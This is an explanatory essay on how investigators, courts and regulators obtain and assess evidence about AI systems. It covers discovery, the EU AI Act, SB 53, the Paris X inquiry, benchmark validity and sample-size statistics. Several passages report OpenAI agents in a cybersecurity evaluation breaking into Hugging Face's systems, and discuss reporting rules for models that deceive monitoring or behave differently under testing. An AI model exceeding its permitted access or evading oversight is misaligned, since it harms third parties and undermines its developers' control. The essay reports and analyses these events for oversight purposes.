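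The judge in the Houston case instead wrote that if a public agency bases major employment decisions on secret algorithms that deny people due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. This remedy protects the vendor's secret and the teachers' jobs, but it works only when someone can stop using the number. It does not help a prosecutor who needs a company's real failure rate to prove a crime.

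### A three-part test for judges

Cen and colleagues propose a test to help judges resolve this circularity. The judge first compares what each side has in the seven categories. The request fails at this step if the party making it could already prove its claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.

The judge then identifies a baseline, the least access that would let the party reproduce the basic facts of its claim. In a hiring case, this might mean running test applications through the software, learning how the employer set it up and seeing an anonymised sample of real applications. A request for more passes only if

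benefit of the request ÷ risk of the request ≥ benefit of the baseline ÷ risk of the baseline.

The benefit is what the party would have to spend to get equivalent access without the company's help. The risk is the harm disclosure could do to the company, weighted by how likely that harm is. A party that asks for no more than the baseline always passes, because the two sides of the inequality are then equal.

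Finally, the company can offer a substitute, such as supervised testing instead of source code. The substitute must be just as useful for proving the claim and must not worsen the ratio. This part of the proposal depends on trading one kind of access for another, a trade that Goyal and colleagues have since measured by experiment. A company that would rather lose the point than show the evidence may also accept an "adverse inference", which lets the judge or jury assume the evidence would have hurt it.

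Suppose a rejected applicant's baseline access is worth $300,000 to her and exposes the software's maker to an expected loss of $10,000. The ratio of benefit to expected loss is 30. She asks for the source code as well, which raises the benefit to $2 million. The maker says that the code has a 5% chance of leaking and that a leak would cost it $10 million, so the expected loss is $500,000. The ratio falls to 4, and the request fails. If the true chance of a leak were 0.5%, the ratio would be 40 and she would get the code.

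The example shows a weakness in the test. The company supplies both the figure for the secret's value and much of the evidence on how likely the secret is to leak, so the judge has to rely on more numbers that outsiders can't easily check. The definition of benefit is also odd, because a collection of training data may be extremely expensive to duplicate and still not help to show whether the software rejects older applicants. A judge would do better to consider how much each item would help to prove the disputed fact.

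The guaranteed minimum is the best part of the proposal. A company could still use confidentiality to shape the access it gives, but not to refuse access entirely. Judges could adopt that rule, and the search for substitutes, without calculating any ratios.

### What American investigators can demand

Government investigators are better placed to obtain evidence than the defendants in the DNA cases were. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that a federal agency may demand information merely because it suspects a violation or wants assurance that there is none. The demand must fall within the agency's authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information.

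Federal prosecutors can subpoena records through a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear evidence in secret and decide whether to bring charges. Under *United States v. R. Enterprises* (1991), a company that objects to a grand jury subpoena on grounds of relevance must show there is no reasonable possibility that the records contain anything relevant. A corporation also cannot withhold its business records by invoking the right against self-incrimination. By contrast, a federal criminal defendant who wants documents before trial must identify them specifically and show that they are relevant and admissible. The 21 refusals in the TrueAllele cases are therefore weak evidence of what a prosecutor could obtain.

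Even strong legal powers can yield little evidence. Companies negotiate, object and redact, and investigators then have to go to a judge or sue, as California did after OpenAI's response to its subpoena. Subpoenas for documents also reach only documents that exist. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, disabled people in Idaho challenged a program that had cut their care budgets, and the court ordered disclosure of the program's training data, formula and results for each person. Despite this broad access, the plaintiffs could not get the records of accuracy and bias tests they had also requested, because the state had never done any such tests.

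Investigators who expect to find no tests should seek permission to run their own. The federal rules for civil lawsuits let a party inspect, sample and test an opponent's electronic information, subject to the limits on discovery. The tests can include measurements the company never made, if the lawyers ask in time and have someone who can carry them out.

The company normally searches its own files, too. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of writers sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated books. According to Cen and colleagues, Meta's representative testified that the company could not find evidence of what it had downloaded, but logs of some downloads surfaced in April 2025. The plaintiffs learned of an internal database of Meta's decisions about data only because a document they had received linked to it. Meta did not search another store of files until September 2025, three months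 after the judge had ruled in its favour on a central copyright question. That search found evidence of downloading that Meta had earlier denied.

For an investigator, an early interview with a former engineer who can name such a database may be worth more than a broader subpoena.

### What the European Union's AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical devices. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

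Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep, and any further information it needs to check their compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, which it can also do to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable models. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and may require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not mention a model's weights, so a company might resist handing them over, although "other technical means" gives the Commission a good argument for requiring them.

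Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that refuses information or access up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The same maximum applies to incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whether deliberate or negligent. A company that gave the Commission a false failure rate could therefore be fined even if it had broken no other rule.

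Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face. Companies that put models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make those models comply.

Article 74 covers high-risk systems, which national authorities supervise. Companies must give these authorities full access to a system's documentation and its training and testing data. An authority can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted checks based on the data and documentation or found those checks insufficient.

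This order makes sense because the authority can show that it needs the code by pointing to tests it has already run, which a defendant like Chubbs could not do. It also spares companies from disclosing code when a simpler check would answer the question. But an authority that suspects a hidden shortcut like the one in FST loses time, because it must first run tests that are unlikely to reveal the shortcut.

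Article 74 is of little use for now. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Until those duties apply, an authority has no binding requirements under the Act to check such a system's code against.

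### Reporting incidents without being asked

A demand for information is useful only if officials know there is something to ask about. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

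According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face attack did not trigger this duty because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. A developer that loses control of a model has to report it under the law's loss-of-control provision only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury, so a break-in to another company's computers is not enough. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

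SB 53 does cover one kind of incident in which nobody gets hurt. A developer must report that a model used deception to evade the developer's controls or monitoring, if this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But the law exempts behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity evaluation. A state lawyer could argue that OpenAI had designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. But the company decides first whether to report, and it can read an ambiguous exemption in its own favour.

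Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before he signed SB 53. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, says the veto was a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Since the attack, OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A stronger law would also bind OpenAI's competitors, so the request could reflect real concern, self-interest or both.

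A better rule would make loss of control the trigger, requiring developers to report when a model escapes a test environment or enters someone else's computers without permission, even if nobody is hurt. Officials would receive more reports of minor events, but they could see a pattern before somebody died.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable in Europe, although future incidents may not be. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. But it exempts much of the research and testing that companies do before they release a model. That exemption could matter a great deal, because the agents that carried out the attack ran on experimental models.

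### When a company's silence counts against it

The EU's new Product Liability Directive somewhat eases the burden of proof for injured people. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules.

Suppose a patient has a stroke after a clinic's program fails to flag her urgent message. Under Article 9 of the directive, she must present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the program's maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds, such as its tests and records of similar failures. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form.

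If the maker does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the program was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient shows that the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If she still faces excessive difficulty in proving her case after disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, she need only show that a defect is likely for the court to have to presume one. The same rule can apply to whether the defect caused her injury. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

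Plausibility is a much easier standard to meet than the one in *Chubbs*. It reduces the problem of needing evidence to obtain evidence, without opening every company's files to anyone who asks. But the directive is for compensating individuals and gives prosecutors no new powers. A presumption of defect can also decide a case without revealing the program's real failure rate. A company might even prefer to pay one patient and keep that rate secret from thousands of others who would want to know it.

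### The Paris investigation of X

French prosecutors have been investigating X, Elon Musk's social-media platform, since early 2025, after members of parliament complained of bias in the algorithm that chooses which posts each user sees (Morales, 2026, *Justicia francesa cita a declarar a Musk y allana sede de X*). In July 2025, X said it had refused the authorities' request for access to the algorithm and for real-time data on users' posts. It called the case political and objected to the experts who would study the material, one of whom had led a campaign encouraging people to leave X.

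The objection to the experts has some force. An official who wants a measurement to persuade a court should choose experts whom the company cannot plausibly call its opponents, or let each side appoint its own. But the objection concerns who should examine the algorithm, and X used it to support denying access to everyone.

In 2023, X published parts of its recommendation code, which describe how the system ranks posts in general. To find out whether X favoured certain politicians in a particular month, an investigator would also need the model and settings in use at the time and records of what users saw.

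French police and Europol, the EU's police agency, searched X's Paris office on 3 February 2026, as Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reported. By then the investigation had expanded to include Grok, X's chatbot, over posts denying the Holocaust and sexualised images of women and children. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April.

On 7 May, the prosecutor's office announced a judicial investigation, which puts investigating judges in charge, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutor asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which is a step towards a possible trial, not a finding of guilt. If any of them ignores a summons, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same legal effect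 as placing them under formal investigation. Musk had denied the original accusations and called the investigation "politically motivated".

In August, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. The book may help the public understand the case, but it also gives X's lawyers another reason to question the office's neutrality.

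The French authorities can search an office in Paris and summon an American executive, but neither guarantees them a working copy of an algorithm that engineers run from abroad. They may need American cooperation to get evidence held in the United States. A regulator that can fine the company or limit its business in the country can press for access more directly.

### Companies' reasons for refusing, and ways to answer them

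AI companies have real reasons to limit access. Meta said it withheld the mix of training data for Llama 2 "for competitive reasons", and a competitor could learn from it. Even access that seems harmless creates a security risk. Goyal and colleagues point out that people can use ordinary queries to work out a model's characteristics, extract some of its training data, train a cheaper imitation or find ways around its safeguards. This risk grows with the number of people who have access, so it is a better argument against publishing a model than against letting one expert test it in a secure room.

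Courts usually answer the trade-secret objection with a protective order, which limits who may see the material and how they may use it. In the Idaho case, a publisher objected to disabled people seeing its copyrighted questionnaire, an input to the budget program. The judge let them view the relevant parts and use them in appeals, under a protective order.

Restrictive terms can still make access worthless. In *Pickett*, TrueAllele's owner offered to let the defence read the code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and without electronic devices or the internet. Reviewers could take only handwritten notes, would be automatically liable for $1 million for a breach, and would have to carry $3 million in insurance. The court found these terms too burdensome to allow a meaningful review. A reviewer probably could not check a large program for errors without running it or searching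 it by computer. A workable order would let the expert use a computer with no internet connection, require a log of the expert's activity, and set penalties proportionate to an actual leak.

Letting investigators search data on machines a company controls keeps the data in the company's hands, but it can put the investigators' work at risk. In the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI let the newspapers search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled, an arrangement the court called "the sandbox". According to Cen and colleagues, the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on the work when OpenAI's engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines in November 2024. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but not the folder structure and file names that made it usable. The two sides disagree about who was to blame.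 An investigator who works in a company's sandbox should keep a separate copy of the search programs and results, with the court's permission if necessary.

The parties later agreed on a simpler search for the newspapers' web addresses and for matching runs of six words. This search takes few resources and discloses little, but it will miss articles that someone paraphrased or copied to another site without the original address, so the resulting count is a minimum.

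Privacy is a stronger objection than secrecy when the evidence is other people's conversations. The newspapers suing OpenAI wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats users had asked it to erase. Those users were not parties to the lawsuit and had no say in the order. The court rejected OpenAI's objection in June, but the parties agreed to end the general order in September. In December, the court ordered the company to produce 20 million anonymised logs.

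Removing names does not always protect people's privacy, because someone may describe an illness or an employer in the chat itself. But an investigator who wants to know how often ChatGPT does something rarely needs to read every conversation. An expert could search the logs on a secure machine and bring out only the counts and a small sample of redacted chats for the other side to check.

Cost is the easiest objection for a company to exaggerate, because the judge doesn't know the company's systems. In the Michigan litigation, a state agency proposed to produce claimants' files by opening each screen, printing it and scanning the page. Opposing lawyers said that a single database query could produce them. The judge would not decide which side was right without hearing from technical staff on both sides, but said that the agency could not treat the most burdensome method as the starting point.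 The agency also estimated that checking contractors' e-mails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The judge did not accept this as a reason to withhold the e-mails, because the agency controlled that cost.

Some requests are too large. OpenAI complained that the newspapers had asked it to admit or deny nearly 500 million statements, which no legal department could do carefully. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, a 2003 employment case, offers a sensible way to handle such requests. The employee wanted old e-mails stored on backup tapes that were expensive to restore. The court had a sample restored first to see how useful the e-mails were, then allowed the wider search and made the employee pay part of the cost. With chat logs, an investigator could start with a random 10,000. If none of them showed the alleged behaviour, its true rate would probably be below about 3 in 10,000, and the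 judge could decide whether behaviour that rare justified the expense of a larger search.

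## What makes a measurement sound enough to rely on?

An official can get a number through a court order or from a cooperative company, but the number may be wrong even if everyone involved is honest. Suppose the maker of the clinics' message-flagging program finds in testing that it flags 98% of urgent messages, while a state laboratory finds that it flags 81%. The two sides could honestly reach different figures because they used different settings or definitions of "urgent", because one of them marked the answers against a faulty key, or because the laboratory tested so few messages that chance accounts for part of the gap. An official can't rely on either figure without ruling out these explanations.

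### What the number counts

A sound metric starts with a definition precise enough that two people working separately would count the same things. The claim "flags 98% of urgent messages" doesn't specify whether a week-old rash is urgent, or whether a flag counts if it appears six hours late. The company should write down its answers before it runs the test. If it decides afterwards, it may unknowingly pick the definition that gives the better score.

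A precise number can still measure the wrong thing, in which case it lacks construct validity. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For the clinics' program, the phenomenon is recognising patients who need help today, the task might be to sort 1,000 stored messages, and the metric is the share of urgent messages the program flags. The task is a poor test of the phenomenon if all the messages come from one hospital whose patients write in full sentences. The metric is also inadequate because it ignores false alarms, so a program that flagged every message would score 100%.

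Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity because they could not observe traits such as personality directly, and their checks work for AI too. Scores on a test should rise and fall with scores on other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not track scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If the program's flags track a message's length more closely than its urgency, the test largely measures length. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two checks to examine 56 AI benchmarks. A regulator will usually care most about predictive validity, which here means that programs with better scores go on to miss fewer sick patients.

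Bean and colleagues reviewed how well published benchmarks meet these standards. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for benchmarks of language models. An AI model screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 experts read the rest, which left 445 benchmarks. Most of the papers (78%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53% of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity.

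Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the rest, a reader cannot tell from the analysis whether one model performed better than another or the difference was due to chance.

The review covers academic papers, and companies' in-house tests may be better or worse. The experts also made judgement calls. When two of them read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the experts would have to disagree far more to turn 16% into a majority.

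A benchmark that is valid for a narrow claim may not be valid for a broader one. Bean and colleagues judge that GSM8K, a well-known set of problems, is a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less sure what it shows about logical reasoning. Advertising that claims more than the evidence supports can break the law. Workado allegedly trained its detector on academic abstracts and sold it for every kind of text.

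### Running the same test twice

Many AI systems choose each word partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different days. Two agents can both average 80% on a set of tasks even if one always succeeds at the same 80% and the other has an 80% chance at every task on every attempt. If a customer needs one task done on five consecutive days, the second agent has only a 33% chance of succeeding every time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues on these grounds that accuracy alone is not enough, and draws on more than 500 runs of 14 models, scored on twelve measures of reliability.

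A result also depends on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems on which earlier models had scored under 2%. Epoch AI, the research group that built FrontierMath with OpenAI's funding, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%.

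Several differences could account for the gap. OpenAI had let the model use much more computing time, and may have given it better supporting software. The version it released was not the one it had tested in December. Epoch also used 290 problems, while OpenAI had used an earlier set of 180. These differences could all arise without OpenAI lying, and its December chart had included a lower score close to Epoch's. But when an outsider tested the public version of o3, it solved fewer than a quarter of the problems. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a product's name what the company tested. The record has to give the exact version, the settings, the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the set of questions.

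Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a record in *TheoPhysEval*. They gave five AI agents 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with an answer that is easy to verify but hard to guess. They report the machines' memory and state that the agents used the highest available reasoning effort, had no spending limit, and had eight hours per problem, or 20 hours for one linked group. They ran each agent once with web search and once without, and published the configuration so that others can repeat the test.

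Test settings can decide whether an answer counts. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 produced no valid answer to one problem in the run with web search because it kept reaching its output limit, but it solved the same problem without web search. A physicist paying for the service would call the first result a failure, but a regulator asking what the model can do would not, because the other run shows it can do the calculation. Officials judging whether a model is dangerous need to measure its best performance, while those checking an advertisement need to measure what customers ordinarily get, and one test seldom does both.

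Testers in 2026 still get inconsistent results. Chandra and colleagues found higher pass rates than those on some other physics benchmarks, although their problems seemed to them more advanced than those in earlier collections such as CritPt. Most other testers do not give agents all the tools they would have in real use, which may explain part of the gap. Recent research also suggests that some physics benchmarks grade answers inaccurately. Chandra and colleagues do not resolve the discrepancy.

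### When the answer key is wrong

The best agent in the physics test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 49 of the 50 answers right when it could search the web. At first it seemed to have failed several more, but Chandra and colleagues rechecked those problems with the experts who had contributed them and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, all of Astra's answers to those problems were right.

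Errors in an answer key lower the score of a system that answers correctly. If three of 100 answers in the key are wrong, a perfect system will probably score 97%, and an official might accuse its maker of exaggerating when it advertises 98%. The danger grows as AI systems improve. A weak system that disagrees with the key is probably wrong, but when a system that beats most specialists disagrees, someone should check the key.

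Testers who re-examine only the answers they marked wrong will find the errors in the answer key that lowered the score, but not the ones that raised it because the system made the same mistake as the key. This probably had little effect on the physics test, because an agent would rarely arrive at an expert's wrong number by accident, but such matches would be common on a multiple-choice test with four options. A fairer method is to give a random sample of all the answers to a new marker who doesn't know their earlier scores.

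For many products, the answer key is made up of human opinions. Whether a message to a clinic is urgent, for example, depends on the nurse who reads it. If two nurses working independently disagree about 5% of the messages, no test that relies on their judgement can show that a program flags 98% of urgent messages rather than 96%. The laboratory should have at least two nurses mark every message, ask a third to resolve the differences and publish how often the first two disagreed.

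Bean and colleagues found that 17% of the benchmarks they reviewed used AI models to mark answers. Chandra and colleagues avoided this by adding specific values to each question, so that the agent had to produce a number that a simple program could compare with the key. They still had to adjust the marking of two questions that turned out not to specify which scientific conventions to use.

### How many test items are enough

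Chance affects every test, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a company advertises a tool as 98% accurate, and it gets 53 of 100 test items right. The standard error, which describes how much results typically vary between samples of this size, is

√(0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.05,

or five percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the result, so it runs from about 43% to 63%. (If testers calculated such an interval for many different samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure.) The advertised 98% is far outside it. If the tool really were 98% accurate, the chance of its getting 53 or fewer right would be less than 1 in 10^50.

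Even ten items could be enough to refute a claim that a tool is 98% accurate, because a tool that accurate would get five or more wrong less than once in a million such tests. Using 100 items lets the checker cover different kinds of material, such as essays, blog posts and news, so that the company can't say the checker chose unusual ones.

Smaller exaggerations take more test items to catch. Suppose a company claims 98% accuracy, and the checker accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing an honest company and wants a 90% chance of catching a false claim. If the true accuracy is 95%, the checker needs about 300 items. If it is 97%, the checker needs about 2,000, and with that many items, errors in the answer key may affect the result more than chance does.

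Proving that a failure almost never happens takes far more work. Let p be the rate at which a program fails, and assume that one trial does not affect another. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n. The checker wants enough trials that a program with a failure rate of p would get through them all only 5% of the time:

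(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p. The minus signs cancel, which leaves

n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Under the statistical rule of three, a checker needs about 300,000 trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000, the rate Pieces advertised for severe errors. The total rises to about 474,000 trials if one failure turns up and about 630,000 if two do.

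| What the checker wants to show | Test items needed |
|---|---|
| A claim of 98% accuracy is false, when the truth is 53% | 100 is ample |
| The same claim is false, when the truth is 95% | About 300 |
| The same claim is false, when the truth is 97% | About 2,000 |
| A failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000, with no failures |
| A failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000, with no failures |

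If a clinician needs five minutes to compare an AI-written summary with a patient's records, checking 300,000 summaries will take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve people working full-time for a year. If clinicians wrongly report a severe error once in 10,000 summaries, they will also raise about 30 false alarms, compared with about three real errors from a program that just meets the limit, so someone will have to examine every alarm again.

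A good product can also fail the test. A program that makes, on average, one severe error in 200,000 summaries is twice as safe as the limit requires, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 300,000 without one. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about one in six million.

Checkers can sometimes save work by concentrating on the dangerous cases. Suppose severe errors occur only in the 1% of summaries that describe a change of medication. If the error rate among those summaries is below 1 in 1,000, the overall rate is below 1 in 100,000, and the checker needs only 3,000 of those summaries to test for the 1 in 1,000 rate. But the checker has to justify the assumption that the other 99% are safe, and unexpected errors are the most likely to prove it wrong.

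Exposing a gross overstatement takes far fewer test items than ruling out rare failures, even when the claimed failure rate is very small. If a company claims fewer than 1 failure in 100,000 and the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 3,000 items has an 80% chance of finding at least two failures. If the claim were true, fewer than 1 in 2,000 such tests would find that many.

An official who doubts a claim of very rare failure should first ask how many trials the company ran. If it ran 2,000 and found no failures, the official can apply the rule of three by dividing three by the number of trials, which gives 0.15%. The trials don't support a claim of any lower failure rate. If the company advertised one, it did so without enough evidence, though the claim may still be correct.

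### From the test to ordinary use

The interval around a test result allows for chance in choosing the test items, but not for later changes in the world. *Beyond Algorithmic Disclosure for AI* (Yoo, 2024) gives the example of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose algorithm did extremely well until Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998, an event unlike anything the algorithm had encountered. Some people explain the failure of the property company Zillow's automated house-buying business the same way, since the pandemic made the housing market behave differently from the past. Yoo notes that more data doesn't help if it comes from the same limited circumstances. A clinic that tests its program on 300,000 messages from one summer learns very little about how the program will perform in a flu epidemic.

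The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, has published guidance on several of these problems. NIST AI 800-3 (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) recommends statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in a score. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the report distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of questions they represent.

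In the physics test, "49 of 50" describes exactly how Astra did on those problems in that run. As an estimate of how it would do on similar problems, the score has a 95% interval from about 89% to 99.9%. This interval assumes that the 50 problems are a random and independent sample. They were not quite random, because the organisers invited experts they knew, and not quite independent, because some problems were linked. Another agent, GLM 5.3, made one sign error early in the linked group, which spoiled several answers. The difference between its scores, 21 with web search and 26 without, came largely from that group.

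NIST's other main document, AI 800-2, is a draft of recommended practices for benchmark tests, which was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, consistent practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible are "only beginning to emerge". The recommended practices are voluntary, so companies can ignore them without breaking the law. They could still be useful in court, because an expert who followed them can point to a standard that the government wrote before the dispute began. A company that departed from them will have to explain why.

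Guidance of this kind covers how to run a test more fully than how to interpret the results. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) expressly excludes interpretation. It also excludes adversarial testing, in which people try to make a system misbehave, and refers readers elsewhere for the special problems of testing agents, which are central to the OpenAI lawsuit.

Two NIST programmes try to bring testing closer to real conditions. ARIA adds adversarial testing and field trials with human users to ordinary model tests (GovCIO Media, *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*). The second programme tests models on data their developers have not seen, and will begin with models that handle both images and text (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). Using unseen data removes one cause of inflated scores, but only a field trial would show, for example,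 that nurses stop reading a program's alerts after many false alarms.

### What courts ask of a measurement

An official who has a sound measurement still has to get it admitted as evidence. In US federal courts, Rule 702 requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case.

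Federal judges assess a method's reliability using the factors the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Besides testability and error rates, which came up in the TrueAllele cases, they consider whether other specialists have reviewed the method, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant experts generally accept it. The list is flexible, so a method can fall short on one factor and still be admissible. Some states apply an older test that depends mainly on general acceptance.

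Lawyers in a case about AI can easily confuse the program's error rate with the error rate of the method used to test it. If a laboratory finds that the clinics' program misses 19% of urgent messages, the 19% is a finding about the program. The error rate that *Daubert* refers to is how often the laboratory's method gives a wrong finding. To estimate that rate and be ready for cross-examination, the expert needs the confidence interval, the rate at which the nurses disagreed and, ideally, a trial of the method on a program whose faults are already known.

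Rule 702 clearly applies when a human expert relies on an AI tool, but less clearly when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who only "pressed the button" before presenting a facial-recognition match. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin, quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), says no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant did it.

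The committee proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The first draft, released for comment in August 2025, applied the requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without an expert. Most commenters thought that term too broad. The revised draft of May 2026 covers only artificial intelligence. It makes the party give notice and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

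Under a draft note to the rule, judges would usually consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. Judges should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how it reaches them, but an expert could overcome this by describing how the developers trained the system and presenting validation studies. Under the draft, a party could therefore rely on measured performance instead of an explanation, much as Konrad and colleagues recommend for regulators.

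Most measurements of AI systems would not come under Rule 707, because the expert who made them would testify. The rule would matter if investigators used an AI model to mark the answers. Suppose a state agency can't afford twelve clinicians for a year, so it has a model check the 300,000 summaries and asks a paralegal to present the results. Under the revised draft, the agency would ordinarily need an expert, and the expert would need evidence that the marking model agrees with clinicians on summaries like these. A careful agency would collect that evidence anyway, because without it the agency couldn't tell whether the model's error count was accurate.

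Rule 707 is not in force and may never be. In May 2026 the committee decided not to advance it, and the revised text would need a new round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

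Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department opposed the proposal, arguing that Rule 702 already covers AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without human experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. Roth's argument is more convincing, because a rule that sets conditions on a practice can hardly encourage it more than having no clear rule does. Investigators can prepare in the same way whether or not the rule is adopted, since the revised draft requires the same kind of proof as Rule 702.

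### The measurement trap

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco doubt that better measurement can solve the problem. They start from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that when people know which number will be used to judge them, they work to improve the number instead of the thing it stands for. Schools teach to the test, for example. AI companies organise much of their development around benchmarks, so scores rise whether or not the systems become safer or more useful. OpenAI disclosed that questions from several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into GPT-4's training data. Gasser and colleagues conclude that stricter tests help for a while but will also become unreliable, and that regulators who rely on fixed metrics will always be catching up.

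They are right that benchmarks wear out, but they overstate how quickly. They write that AI models adapt to an evaluation while it is going on, with no human involved, but a finished model's weights normally stay the same during testing. The adaptation comes when a company trains the next version or chooses between versions by their scores. (A model that recognises a test and behaves differently during it is a separate problem.) A test that nobody at the company has seen can therefore still give a sound measurement of the version now on sale.

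The trap also affects officials who set targets much more than those who check past claims. If a regulator announces that every program must flag 95% of urgent messages, companies will aim for that number. When an investigator checks a claim in last year's brochure, the company has already made the claim and can't go back to prepare for a test it didn't expect.

Regulators can't do without metrics because, as *Directions of Technical Innovation for Regulatable AI Systems* puts it, "a requirement that cannot be checked will not provide effective protection". Gasser and colleagues would also keep metrics, but they want regulators to use several that limit one another, check regularly whether each still tracks what it should, and let benchmarks expire unless someone validates them again.

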